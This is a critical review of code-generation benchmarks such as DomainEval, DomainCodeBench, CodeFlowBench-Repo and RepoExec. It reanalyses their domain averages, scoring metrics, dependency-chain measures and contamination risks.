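The requirement to run in a sandbox favours code that needs no server, screen or special device. Several of the Network examples, including `parse_cookie` and `is_valid_ipv6_address`, process text and need no connection. The Visualization examples include `hsl_to_rgb`, which converts one colour code to another. Its output is much easier to check than a finished chart.

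The length limits remove long procedures and short wrappers that mostly pass their inputs to another function. Zhu and colleagues exclude the long procedures partly because they might not fit into a model's input, a more serious constraint in 2024 than now.

After filtering, the open-source model Qwen2-72B wrote a description of each function from its code. It also came second of the 12 models tested, and may have benefited from reading its own descriptions, as gpt-4 may have on EvoCodeBench.

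### Averaging over unequal domains

Computation accounts for 69.5% of the 2,454 tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of functions and tests in computation repositories. The proportions therefore reflect what the pipeline kept from 91 chosen repositories, and there is no reason to expect programmers' work to be split among domains in the same way.

With such unequal domains, the method of averaging can change which model comes first. If domain *d* has *n*ᵈ tasks and a model's pass@1 there is *p*ᵈ, then over *D* domains

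$$\text{plain average} = \frac{\sum_d n_d\,p_d}{\sum_d n_d} \qquad\qquad \text{domain average} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d p_d$$

The plain average weights every task equally, while the domain average weights every domain equally. Zhu and colleagues report the domain average. The table below gives both averages, calculated by converting their percentages into numbers of solved tasks.

| Model | Computation (of 1,705) | Other domains (of 749) | Plain average | Domain average |
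|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,422 | 365 | 72.8% | 51.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1,288 | 381 | 68.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,380 | 280 | 67.6% | 40.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1,297 | 357 | 67.4% | 49.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo leads Phi-3-medium by almost five points on the plain average but trails it by 1.5 on the domain average. Llama-2-13B, a general chat model, is nine points behind the programming model CodeLlama-34B on the domain average. It narrowly beats CodeLlama-34B on the plain average because its lead in Computation outweighs its much worse results in all the other domains.

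The domain average is fairer to small domains but noisier, because one Cryptography task counts as much as 17 Computation tasks. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.9 points for the plain average and 1.6 for the domain average. Phi-3-medium's 1.5-point lead could easily be chance, but Llama-2-13B's nine-point deficit is too large to be easily explained by chance.

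A builder can also drop the dominant domain. *CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this when it reused DomainEval's other five domains to study chains of dependent functions.

### Are the models weak at cryptography?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models are good at computation but fall short in cryptography and system programming. Llama-2-13B has the largest gap, scoring 80.94% in Computation and 12% in Cryptography. These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning behind the conclusion applies to any benchmark that reports scores by domain.

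GPT-4o-mini, the best model tested, solved 90.4% of the Computation tasks and 43 of the 100 Cryptography tasks. The 95% interval for the Cryptography score is 34% to 53%, so chance does not explain the gap.

That interval assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics package for model evaluations, reports that standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Its example is repeated answers to the same question, but tasks that share a repository raise the same problem. Even with margins three times as wide, GPT-4o-mini's range of about 14% to 72% in Cryptography would not overlap with its range of 86% to 95% in Computation.

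The order of the two lowest domains is much less certain. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored higher in Cryptography (40%) than in System (36%), and CodeQwen1.5 scored 37% in both.

The models did much worse on these Cryptography tasks than on these Computation tasks, but the subject may not be the reason. Code length does not seem to explain the gap, since Computation has the highest scores and also the longest solutions, averaging 63 lines compared with 34 to 42 in the other domains. These counts include the surrounding code that a function needs. The models are given that code, so the extra lines may even help.

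Familiarity is a more likely explanation. numpy, pandas and scikit-learn are among the most widely used and copied Python projects, while the Cryptography list includes niche repositories such as crypto-attacks and badsecrets. DomainEval has no date limit, so models may have seen many of the Computation solutions in training. Zhu and colleagues argue that running the pipeline on updated code guards against contamination, but that does not protect the tasks they had already scored.

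EvoCodeBench, by contrast, took its tasks from repositories less than six months old. Among its domains with at least ten tasks, gpt-4 did worst in Scientific Engineering, the one closest to Computation. This reversal shows that a domain can look easy or hard depending on which repositories represent it. It doesn't prove that memorization was the cause, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

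There is also some evidence of real gaps in knowledge. One Cryptography task is to recover the two prime factors of an RSA key, which requires the square root of an enormous whole number. GPT-4o-mini wrote `int(discriminant**0.5)`, which crashes because it converts the number to a floating-point value, and these cannot hold anything much above 10³⁰⁸. The reference solution uses `math.isqrt`, which works on whole numbers of any size. A programmer used to cryptographic code would probably know to avoid this mistake.

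One example cannot show how much of a 49-point gap comes from missing knowledge. A better test, which Zhu and colleagues do not run, would compare functions from different domains that are similar in length, number of dependencies, test coverage and repository popularity.

DomainEval also tests whether more attempts help. With five attempts per task, average scores rise to 88.57% in Computation and 40.25% in Cryptography, so the gap hardly changes. The paper warns that extra attempts may even increase the differences between domains, which happened for four of the 12 models. The differences narrowed for the other eight.

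### The disagreement with BigCodeBench

According to Zhu and colleagues, BigCodeBench led to the opposite conclusion, that models are good at cryptography. They see no conflict, because BigCodeBench tests whether a model can call existing library functions, such as one for encryption, whereas DomainEval tests whether it can write such functions itself.

This explanation is plausible and fits the RSA task, but not all of DomainEval's tasks. Zhu and colleagues illustrate Cryptography with `derive_key`, which consists of a single call to the library function `HKDF` and a return statement. The functions that load test data neither implement encryption nor call it. Differences in repositories, descriptions or tests could also account for the disagreement.

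Zhu and colleagues could have tested their explanation by dividing the 100 Cryptography tasks into those that mainly call a library and those that implement an algorithm. If they are right, models should do much better on the library tasks. The paper reports no such comparison, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### DomainCodeBench: domains from online discussion

DomainEval's domains are kinds of programming, whereas Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose kinds of product, such as games or mobile apps, so that developers could see which model suits their own work. Their benchmark, DomainCodeBench, introduced in *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?*, has 2,400 tasks in 15 programming languages, with 200 in each of 12 domains.

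DomainCodeBench drew its domains from posts published between January 2020 and June 2024 on technology news sites, blogs and developer forums, including TechCrunch, Hacker News and Stack Overflow. The team applied Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. Because the method produces keywords but not domain names, the team ranked the keywords by frequency and assigned the top 200 to domains by hand.

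The resulting domains were blockchain, cloud services, data analysis, deep learning, desktop applications, distributed systems, enterprise applications, games, the Internet of Things (connected devices), mobile, robotics and web development. EvoCodeBench's list was based on the popularity of Python packages. This one reflects what people discussed online, which may explain why blockchain has its own domain while databases and security have none.

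The team then divided each domain into subdomains by its common frameworks and platforms. Games, for example, has six subdomains, including the engines Unity3D, Unreal Engine and Godot. For each subdomain, it searched GitHub for projects built on that technology and ranked them by stars.

People then chose the functions by hand, rejecting general code, such as a sorting routine in a web project, in favour of business logic and calls to domain-specific libraries. Five annotators with more than five years of programming experience rewrote the descriptions. For each description, one annotator did the rewriting, another reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. The code dates from before 2023, so this rewriting is the main protection against contamination, and it has the same limits as in CoderEval.

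### Scoring without running the code

Zheng and colleagues ran no tests. Tasks in 15 languages and dozens of frameworks would have needed many complicated environments, and the team judged this too expensive. They scored answers with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles the reference solution. It is a weighted average of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha B + \beta B_w + \gamma S + \delta F$$

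Here *B* is the overlap in short sequences of words and symbols, and *B*ʷ is the same overlap with more weight on the language's keywords. *S* measures how well the grammatical structure matches, and *F* measures how well the flow of values between variables matches. The four weights add up to 1.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem with this score. The task is to write a Go function that sends a transaction to a blockchain contract. The reference solution ends by passing the contract's address, `&c.address`, but the model's version passes the sender's address, `&opts.From`. The transaction would go to the wrong place, yet CodeBLEU would be high because the two programs are otherwise the same. A correct solution written in another way could score much lower.

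Researchers disagree about how well CodeBLEU reflects quality in general. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced the measure, reports correlations of at least 0.97 with human ratings on three kinds of task. *CodeBERTScore* (2023), which proposes a rival measure, found correlations of only 0.35 to 0.54, depending on the type of correlation. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) checked 100 programs that ChatGPT had written from text descriptions with the best-scoring prompts, and found that only 31 did the same thing as the reference.

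In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) compared CodeBLEU and five similar measures with developers' ratings to find how large a score difference must be before people agree about which model is better. On a set of one-line Python programs, no measure was reliable for differences below five points. On a set of highly regular classes from a card game, two points were enough.

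These thresholds come from other kinds of code, so they are only a rough guide to DomainCodeBench, but the leads there are small. The best model leads the second-best by less than five points in every domain, and by less than two in seven of the 12. In distributed systems, DeepSeekCoder-33B beats CodeLlama-34B by 42.27 to 42.14.

Comparisons between domains are even less reliable. The ten models' CodeBLEU scores average about 45 in blockchain and 34 in web development, but the domains also use different languages, and some require more boilerplate, which a model can match without solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU does not fully show whether code runs or passes tests. Tests are practical on a smaller scale, and the later benchmark *KoCo-Bench* includes them for coding tasks from 25 projects in six domains.

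### Do general scores predict domain scores?

Zheng and colleagues tested ten models and compared the results with the models' HumanEval scores. They report a "performance decoupling", meaning the best general models are not consistently the best in particular domains. Their main example is GPT-4, which leads HumanEval by 31 points but comes first only in games and mobile, while DeepSeekCoder-33B leads in the other ten domains.

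Their own figures, however, show a fairly close relationship. The table averages each model's 12 domain scores.

| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | Average CodeBLEU over domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.5 | 40.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.4 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 50.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.1 | 37.9 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.6 | 37.9 |
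| StarCoder | 34.8 | 35.5 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.1 | 34.1 |

The top three models on HumanEval are also the top three on the domain average, though in a different order, and the same model is last on both. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.88. This figure is imprecise with only ten models, but it suggests that in 2024 HumanEval scores predicted average domain scores well.

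A general score is less helpful for choosing between similar models in one domain. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B have the same HumanEval score, but DeepSeekCoder-6.7B leads by more than seven points in blockchain and mobile, which is enough to take seriously. StarCoder2-15B leads in games and deep learning, but only by about two points, which is too little to take seriously.

GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because HumanEval and DomainCodeBench differ in scoring method as well as subject. HumanEval runs tests, while DomainCodeBench uses CodeBLEU to measure similarity to the original code. GPT-4 may write working code in a style further from the reference. The team could have separated the two effects by also scoring the HumanEval answers with CodeBLEU, or by running tests on a sample of the domain tasks.

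The basic prompt also contained only the description and the function's signature. Annotators found that the most frequent cause of the models' errors was insufficient understanding of the project, with a reported frequency of 0.97. In one example, GPT-4 used `self.accounts`, which did not exist, where the reference solution called the project's own `self.read_group`. GPT-4 had not seen the project, so this error reveals little about its knowledge of enterprise software.

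Adding similar code from the same repository to the prompt raised a model's score more than adding the definitions of the functions it needed. CodeLlama-7B gained 10.5 points from similar code and 6.1 from the definitions. Similar code may well help a model write a correct answer, but it also gives the model wording to imitate, and imitation raises the CodeBLEU score whether or not the program works.

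### Repository labels, function labels and quotas

A repository label is easy to assign and check. It suits a team that wants to know how a model will do on the ordinary code of, say, a networking project, since that code includes plenty of text handling and date arithmetic that the project's developers also need. But Zhu and colleagues use repository labels to draw conclusions about skill in cryptography itself, and functions that merely come from a cryptography project add noise to that measurement.

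Function labels, as in EvoCodeBench, are better for measuring a particular skill, but they require a judgement about every function, and many functions could reasonably have two labels. Zheng and colleagues combine the methods by choosing repositories by framework and then selecting functions by hand. The resulting scores therefore measure performance on the specialized part of each domain, and could understate or overstate how well a model does on a whole project.

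Domains vary internally under either kind of label. Within enterprise applications, nine of the models average 39.8 on supply-chain software and 31.6 on software for managing staff. That eight-point gap is most of the 11-point range between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 12 domains, so choosing different subdomains could change their ranking.

Equal quotas avoid tiny samples. If DomainCodeBench had tests, a pass rate near 50% on 200 independent tasks would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. At the same pass rate, DomainEval's margin is about ten points in its smallest domains and 2.4 in Computation, where the extra precision helps little in comparing domains.

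DomainCodeBench gives its 12 domains equal quotas regardless of how common each kind of work is, so its average score doesn't reflect any actual programmer's workload. DomainEval sets no quotas, and its overall score would be meaningful if its sample represented the code people write, but the share of each domain depends on which functions had usable tests. Equal quotas with a separate score for each domain at least let a company weight the domains by its own work, so a games studio could ignore the blockchain score.

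## CodeFlowBench-Repo: measuring chains of dependent functions

DomainEval supplies the helper functions and requires a model to write only the function that calls them. In *CodeFlowBench*, Wang and colleagues converted some DomainEval tasks into chains in which the model also writes the helpers, starting with those that depend on no others. The resulting dataset, CodeFlowBench-Repo, can therefore measure dependency depth, which EvoCodeBench and DomainEval do not. It is the smaller part of the benchmark; the larger part, CodeFlowBench-Comp, contains 5,258 problems from Codeforces contests.

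### From one function to three subproblems

The paper illustrates the method with code from mitmproxy, a tool for inspecting web traffic. This is a simplified version:

```python
def default_port(scheme):
    return {"http": 80, "https": 443}.get(scheme)

def hostport(scheme, host, port):
    if default_port(scheme) == port:
        return host
    return f"{host}:{port}"

def unparse(scheme, host, port, path=""):
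    if path == "*":
        path = ""
    return f"{scheme}://{hostport(scheme, host, port)}{path}"
```

The function `unparse` assembles a web address. It calls `hostport`, which adds the port number to the host name unless the port is the default. `hostport` calls `default_port` to find the default port.

The pipeline parses this code and works out which functions call which, ignoring Python's built-in functions. This gives a dependency tree with `unparse` at the top. The pipeline then sorts the functions so that each comes after the ones it calls: `default_port`, `hostport`, `unparse`. Each function becomes a subproblem, and a language model writes its description.

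DomainEval has tests only for `unparse`. The pipeline runs them, records the inputs and output of every helper call, and uses these records as the helpers' tests. The mitmproxy test calls `unparse` five times. After removing duplicates, the pipeline has five tests for `unparse`, four for `hostport` and two for `default_port`.

Tests made this way cover only the cases that the top-level tests use. The original `default_port` also accepts byte strings and returns `None` for an unknown scheme, but its two tests check only that `"http"` gives 80 and `"https"` gives 443. A version that returned 443 for everything except `"http"` would pass.

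The descriptions may be a bigger problem. When Wang and colleagues had people rate the subproblem descriptions, the raters judged only 66% complete and thought an engineer could write the function and pass its tests from the description alone in only 73% of cases. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the quality was high. The ratings probably concern the contest problems, though the team generated the repository descriptions in a similar way. If each description had an independent 73% chance of being sufficient, all three in a chain like mitmproxy's would be sufficient less than 40% of the time. The model also sees a description of the overall problem, which may fill some gaps.

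### Turns, levels and Pass Depth

In the multi-turn setting, the model writes one function per turn. It receives the function's signature and description, the description of the overall problem, and the code it has already written. If a function fails its tests, the attempt ends. In the single-turn setting, the model receives all the signatures and descriptions at once and writes every function in one answer.

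The number of turns is the number of functions to write. For `unparse`, the number of turns and the dependency depth are both three. Pass Depth is the number of levels a model completes before it fails, so a model that writes `default_port` and `hostport` correctly but gets `unparse` wrong has a Pass Depth of 2. Average Pass Depth is the mean over problems, so if the same model also solved a one-function problem, its average would be 1.5.

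The paper defines Pass Depth as

$$\text{PD} = D - d$$

where *D* is the total depth and *d* the level at which the model is working when it stops. The result depends on how the levels are numbered, and the paper's examples number them from opposite ends. In the mitmproxy example, the lowest helper has depth 0 and `unparse` has depth 2. In a contest example, the top-level function has depth 0 and its helper has depth 1.

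A model that fails at `default_port` has completed nothing and should score 0, but the mitmproxy numbering gives 3 − 0 = 3 and the contest numbering gives 3 − 2 = 1. The formula works only if the top level is number 1, so that *d* counts the unfinished levels. The published scores fit this reading.

Wang and colleagues also define Dependency Structure Complexity:

$$\text{DSC} = \frac{\text{turns}}{\text{depth}}$$

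For `unparse` this is 3/3, or 1. The lending-library function `fine` also has a depth of three, but it has three helpers (`days_late`, `next_open_day` and `is_holiday`), which makes four turns and a DSC of 4/3, or 1.33. DSC is the average width of the tree, so a chain of two functions and a chain of twenty both have a DSC of 1.

Success rates fall as DSC rises. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 30% of the problems in the lowest DSC band and none in the highest. But at any given depth, a higher DSC means more functions to write, and a multi-turn attempt succeeds only if all of them pass. A model that gets each function right 80% of the time would complete three functions in 51% of attempts and six in 26%, even if the structure of the tree had no effect.

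### Seventy chains from 2,454 tasks

Very few DomainEval tasks contain a chain of dependent functions. Wang and colleagues report that the Computation tasks, more than two thirds of the total, all produced empty trees because their code mostly calls libraries. Of the 749 tasks in the other five domains, 70 became multi-turn problems. The team then added 12 single-function problems per domain to balance the set.

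These figures imply a total of 130 problems (70 + 60), but the paper reports each domain's share only as a percentage, and those percentages fit a total of 129. The percentages also imply that Visualization has 11 problems, fewer than the 12 the team says it added there.

The numbers agree if Visualization received 11 additions instead of 12 and contributed no chains of its own. Subtracting 12 from each of the other four domains then leaves 70. The last column of the table shows this reconstruction.

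| Domain | DomainEval tasks | CodeFlowBench-Repo problems | Probable number of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 100 | 37 | 25 |
| Cryptography | 100 | 30 | 18 |
| Network | 256 | 28 | 16 |
| Basic | 107 | 23 | 11 |
| Visualization | 186 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 749 | 129 | 70 |

The paper reports that 56.6% of the problems need more than one turn. That would be 73 problems, three more than have multiple levels, so three single-level problems seem to contain more than one function.

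Selecting for depth also changed the mix of domains. It kept about a quarter of the System tasks, 6% of the Network tasks and probably none of the Visualization tasks. The set therefore probably tests no chains in Visualization, although the published charts show it as balanced across five domains.

### One function at a time or all at once

Every model in the paper scored lower in the multi-turn setting. The table shows pass@1 on CodeFlowBench-Repo for some of the 19 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

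| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.7% | 33.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.6% | 33.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 42.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6% | 17.3% |

The order of the top four models in the multi-turn column means little. GPT-5 leads Claude 4.5 Sonnet by about two problems, and the paper gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points for each score.

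The gap between the settings is much larger, and the single-function problems partly hide it. The scores imply that the team graded about 127 problems, 58 of them with a single function. GPT-5 solved 62 of the 127 in the single-turn setting, where it wrote everything at once, and 44 in the multi-turn setting, where it wrote one function per turn. Those 44 included 28 of the single-function problems. The two settings are almost the same for a single function, and if GPT-5 solved 28 of those problems both times, then it solved 34 of the 69 deeper problems in the single-turn setting but only 16 in the multi-turn setting.

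Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of keeping track of earlier code and fitting new functions into it. This may well be part of the explanation, but grading is also stricter in the multi-turn setting. A multi-turn attempt must pass separate tests for every helper, whereas the single-turn prompt mentions tests only for the final function. A model that writes everything at once can divide the work between its helpers differently and still get the right final result, but the same choice would end a multi-turn attempt.

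The multi-turn prompt may also affect results, since asking the model to return just the function could lead it to omit a needed import. In one of the paper's contest examples, DeepSeek-V3 called `gcd` without importing it and failed every test shown. The team classified three models' errors on repository problems by hand. Missing imports, constants and shared state made up 18% to 23% of the errors, while misunderstood instructions or misused helpers made up 41% to 56%.

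Stopping at the first failure seems to matter less. On 100 sampled problems, the team replaced each failed function with the reference solution and let the model continue. The average number of functions solved rose only from 0.80 to 0.87 for GPT-5 and from 1.19 to 1.35 for Gemini 3 Flash. The team concludes that a model that fails an early helper would usually have failed later functions too. But if the sample resembled the contest set, where problems average about two functions, few functions usually remained after a failure.

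Contamination is harder to rule out for the repository problems than for the contest problems. CodeFlowBench compares older and newer contest problems and finds no consistent drop in scores on the newer ones, but it reports no such check for the repository problems. It also argues that splitting a program into subproblems makes a memorized solution less useful. That is reasonable for the contest solutions, which a language model had reorganized into functions. But the repository subproblems are the original public functions with their original names, so a model that remembers one, such as mitmproxy's `hostport`, can write it out.

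### The five problems at depth four

Average Pass Depth seems to show that models do better on deeper chains. GPT-5's average rises from 0.483 on problems with one level to 3.200 on those with four. But the highest possible score also rises, from 1 to 4. Even a model with the same chance *p* of completing each level would have a rising average, because its expected Pass Depth is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^D$$

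With *p* = 0.5, this gives 0.50, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94 for depths one to four, even though the chance of finishing the whole chain falls from 50% to 6%.

Dividing each average by the depth gives the share of levels completed, which is easier to compare across depths. The number of problems at each depth is reconstructed from the published scores.

| Model | Depth 1 (58 problems) | Depth 2 (51) | Depth 3 (13) | Depth 4 (5) |
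|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.483 (48%) | 1.020 (51%) | 1.385 (46%) | 3.200 (80%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.448 (45%) | 1.039 (52%) | 1.615 (54%) | 3.200 (80%) |
| o1-mini | 0.362 (36%) | 0.860 (43%) | 1.615 (54%) | 3.600 (90%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.414 (41%) | 0.470 (24%) | 1.385 (46%) | 0.600 (15%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.310 (31%) | 0.451 (23%) | 0.615 (21%) | 0.800 (20%) |

The last column suggests that there are only five depth-four problems. Each problem's Pass Depth is a whole number, so an average over five problems must be a multiple of 0.2, as the depth-four averages of all 19 models are. With ten problems, about half of the averages would be expected to fall on odd tenths, such as 3.1 or 0.7.

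The overall averages confirm this. Based on the counts in the table, GPT-5 completed 28 levels at depth one, 52 at depth two, 18 at depth three and 16 at depth four. The total is 114 levels over 127 problems, an average of 0.898, which matches the overall figure in the paper. The same calculation gives the published 0.913 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Five problems are too few to support a conclusion about deep chains. The 2024 model o1-mini averages 0.4 levels more than GPT-5 at depth four, a total difference of two levels across the five problems. The paper's standard error for GPT-5 at this depth is 0.43. If GPT-5 had failed the first helper in one of the chains it completed, its average would have fallen from 3.2 to 2.4.

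The functions at the bottom of a chain are often as simple as `default_port`, so a deeper problem may just contain more easy levels. The jump to 80% for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet therefore doesn't show that long chains are easy either. Dividing by depth removes the effect of the higher maximum but not this difference in difficulty.

The paper's broader claim, that performance falls as dependencies become more complex, therefore depends on the contest problems. The evaluation used 1,000 of these. The 523 with two levels and 165 with three are enough for useful comparisons, but only 24 had four levels and 5 had more. The claim that even the best models fail on problems with more than six turns is based on seven problems, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all seven about 8% of the time.

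The contest results also show that depth is a poor measure of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 18.5% of the single-function problems but completed 43% of the levels in two-level problems. Wang and colleagues note that some hard contest problems, such as those in number theory, need only one function.

Finding 100 chains of depth four in repositories would take about 15,000 tasks like DomainEval's, at the rate of five in 749 (0.7%).

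### What the tree leaves out

The dependency tree includes only functions defined in the code that DomainEval extracted. In the mitmproxy example, all three functions come from the same file. If `hostport` had been in another file, the extracted code might have contained only an import statement, in which case the tree would have been at least one level shallower.

DomainEval's `free_physmem`, which imports its helper `sh` from another file in psutil, probably illustrates this. A person reading the repository would count `sh` as a cross-file dependency, but a parser given only the extracted code would treat it like a function from an outside library.

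The same limitation may explain why the Computation tasks produced no trees. A function inside numpy or pandas can import other parts of its own project, and those imports look like library calls once the function is extracted. Wang and colleagues describe the Computation code as centred on library calls. When the code comes from the libraries themselves, some of those calls probably lead to further chains within the project, so an empty tree is weak evidence that a function has no helpers.

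The tree also leaves out dependencies other than functions and classes. In the lending-library program, `fine` needs the constant `DAILY_RATE`, which the tree cannot include. CodeFlowBench-Repo therefore tests whether a model can build short chains of functions that fit together in one extract, which is a narrower skill than working with a whole repository's dependencies.

### Tracing real calls with RepoReasoner

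Running the program gives a fuller record of its function calls. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by a different team, traced the calls made while a project's own tests ran. The trace includes calls into other files and shows which version of a method Python used.

CodeFlowBench-Repo began with 100 Python repositories, mostly scientific software. Only 15 passed all their tests and produced usable traces, and 14 contributed to the final data. A trace records only the calls that the tests trigger, so it misses dependencies on untested paths.

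RepoReasoner has 169 call-chain tasks. In each, the model receives a test and a set of repository files, some of them irrelevant, and lists the files the test uses when it runs. For a test of `fine`, the answer would include `loans.py` and `calendar_rules.py`. The strictest score includes file order, but the answer does not name functions, so a chain of twenty functions in one file would count as one file.

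The models usually named correct files but missed many others. With only relevant files in the prompt, 91% of the files that GPT-4.1 Mini named were correct, but it found only 36% of those it should have named. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of fully correct answers, at 21.3%. *RepoReasoner* concludes that models recognize direct imports but have trouble following dependencies through several files.

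The low recall may have a simpler explanation, which is that some of the correct files were missing from the prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was given every file in the true chain or only a subset, and the prompt was limited to 20,000 tokens. If correct files were missing, no model could have found them all by reading the code it was given. If the setting without irrelevant files included every correct file, a model could have scored perfectly on precision and recall by listing every file it was given. Reporting recall separately for files one, two and three steps away would test the team's explanation directly, but the published results combine them.

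RepoReasoner also asks models to predict the value that a test expects, and includes rewritten tasks with new inputs to check for memorization. Given the files it needed, GPT-4.1 Mini got 66.6% of the original tasks right and 58.8% of the rewritten ones. All seven models did worse on the rewritten tasks, which the team takes as evidence of memorization. But the tool that rewrote the tests had instructions to make them more complex, so at least part of the drop could come from harder questions.

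### Longer chains by quota in DependEval

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DependEval*, obtained many more chains from import statements, which can be read without running the code. Their benchmark covers 2,683 repositories in eight programming languages. An import shows that one file can use another, but not which functions it calls, if any. The links are therefore less precise than RepoReasoner's traces, but much easier to collect.

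In the simplest task, the model orders a set of files so that each comes after the files it depends on. DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall in the paper, got the exact order right for 48% of the Java tasks and 89% of the JavaScript tasks. Exact matching can be too strict. If `loans.py` imported two files that did not depend on each other, either could come first, but only the order in the answer key would count as correct.

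Another task asks the model to add a feature across a chain of two, three or four files. GPT-4o proposed the features and wrote the first version of each solution, and human annotators corrected them. Another language model then scored the answers against the corrected code. As with DomainCodeBench, this means code that does not work can still score well.

For DependEval, Du and colleagues selected chains of each length, which gave them 287 editing tasks with chains of four files, compared with five four-level problems in CodeFlowBench-Repo. The lengths are not equivalent, since DependEval counts files and CodeFlowBench-Repo counts levels of functions, and DependEval's repositories are all smaller than one megabyte. But 287 tasks would be enough to show whether longer chains are harder for models. DependEval's main results table doesn't show this because it averages the editing scores over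 all chain lengths.

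## RepoExec and HumanEvo: what the model is shown of the repository

Unlike CodeFlowBench-Repo, which makes a model write a function's helpers, RepoExec supplies the helpers and varies how much of their code the model sees. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024) introduced it in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* to test whether a model needs a helper's full code or only its name and inputs, and whether the model uses the helper or writes its own version. HumanEvo concerns the rest of the repository. A model may score too high if it can see code that developers wrote after the target function.

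### Helpers from a parser, tests from a model

RepoExec has 355 Python tasks, and 22.8% of them need code from another file. The repositories come from earlier studies of automatic test generation and install without manual work. Hai and colleagues kept functions that have detailed docstrings and produce an output a test can check.

RepoExec's tool, pydepcall, finds each function's dependencies by parsing the code without running it. It lists the names the function uses, except its parameters and type annotations, and looks for each name's definition. If the definition is in another file, the tool follows the import statements. For `fine` in the lending library, it should return `days_late`, `DAILY_RATE` and `next_open_day`. The tool can follow a chain of helpers through up to 100 levels, but RepoExec uses only the first level, so a prompt for `fine` would not include `is_holiday`.

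DevEval discarded functions without working tests, but Hai and colleagues used models to write new tests. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote up to 20 assertions for each function, and the pipeline ran them on the reference solution. When an assertion failed, the pipeline replaced the expected value with the reference solution's actual output. It ran each test ten times and discarded those with inconsistent results. GPT-3.5 then wrote more tests for unusual inputs and for lines that the first tests had missed. This raised average line coverage, the share of a function's lines that the tests execute, from 92.46% to 96.25%. Tasks ended up with about 99 tests on average.

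Since the expected values come from the reference solution, the tests also enforce its bugs and undocumented choices. If the reference solution returns `None` for a bad input and the docstring does not mention this, an answer that raises an error will fail. The paper does not describe checking the tests against the docstrings, so it is unknown how many tasks have overly strict tests or underspecified descriptions.

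### Full code, docstrings or signatures

RepoExec has three context settings. The full setting includes the complete code of every direct dependency and averages 363 tokens per prompt. The medium setting removes the bodies of functions and classes but keeps their signatures and docstrings (253 tokens). The small setting keeps only the signatures (180 tokens). The table gives pass@1 for four models from 2023 and 2024.

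| Model | Full code | Signatures and docstrings | Signatures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 40.93% | 35.92% | 39.80% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 38.65% | 32.96% | 35.66% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27.77% | 18.70% | 23.27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.27% | 23.15% | 22.59% |

Most models did worse with docstrings than without them, probably because of the prompt's layout. In the medium setting, every helper function appears as a signature and docstring with no body, just like the target function. Some models continued the pattern and returned an empty function, as StarCoder2 did in more than 31% of its answers.

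Hai and colleagues conclude that full code works best for all models. That holds for the prompts in the table, which place the context before the unfinished function. But with prompts that gave explicit instructions, two of the four models tested in all three settings did best with signatures and docstrings. It is safer to conclude that signatures alone often work nearly as well as full code at half the length.

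Even the small setting gives the model an advantage, because it lists exactly the functions and variables that the reference solution uses, which a programmer would have to find first.

In another experiment, models saw the error messages from failed tests and could try again. GPT-3.5 rose from 27.04% to 41.97% after three rounds. These messages came from the hidden tests, so the higher figure is not comparable with an ordinary pass@1.

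### The Dependency Invocation Rate

The Dependency Invocation Rate (DIR) is the share of the reference solution's dependencies that also appear in the model's code. EvoCodeBench's Recall@k uses the same fraction but takes the best of *k* programs.

One of the tasks is `maybe_future`, from the web framework Tornado. A future is an object that stands for a result that may not be ready yet. The function returns its input unchanged if it is already a future, and otherwise wraps it in one. This is a simplified version of the reference solution:

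```python
def maybe_future(x):
    if is_future(x):
        return x
    wrapped = _create_future()
    wrapped.set_result(x)
    return wrapped
```

It uses two helpers, `is_future` and `_create_future`. One model called `is_future` but created the new object directly with `Future()`, which gives a DIR of 50%. Another model used neither helper and scored 0%. Both answers passed all the tests.

The low scores here point to real differences. `_create_future` also cleans up the debugging information attached to the new object, and both answers skip that step. The second answer also treats other kinds of waiting operation specially, although the docstring limits the function to futures. The tests caught neither problem, despite the benchmark's high line coverage.

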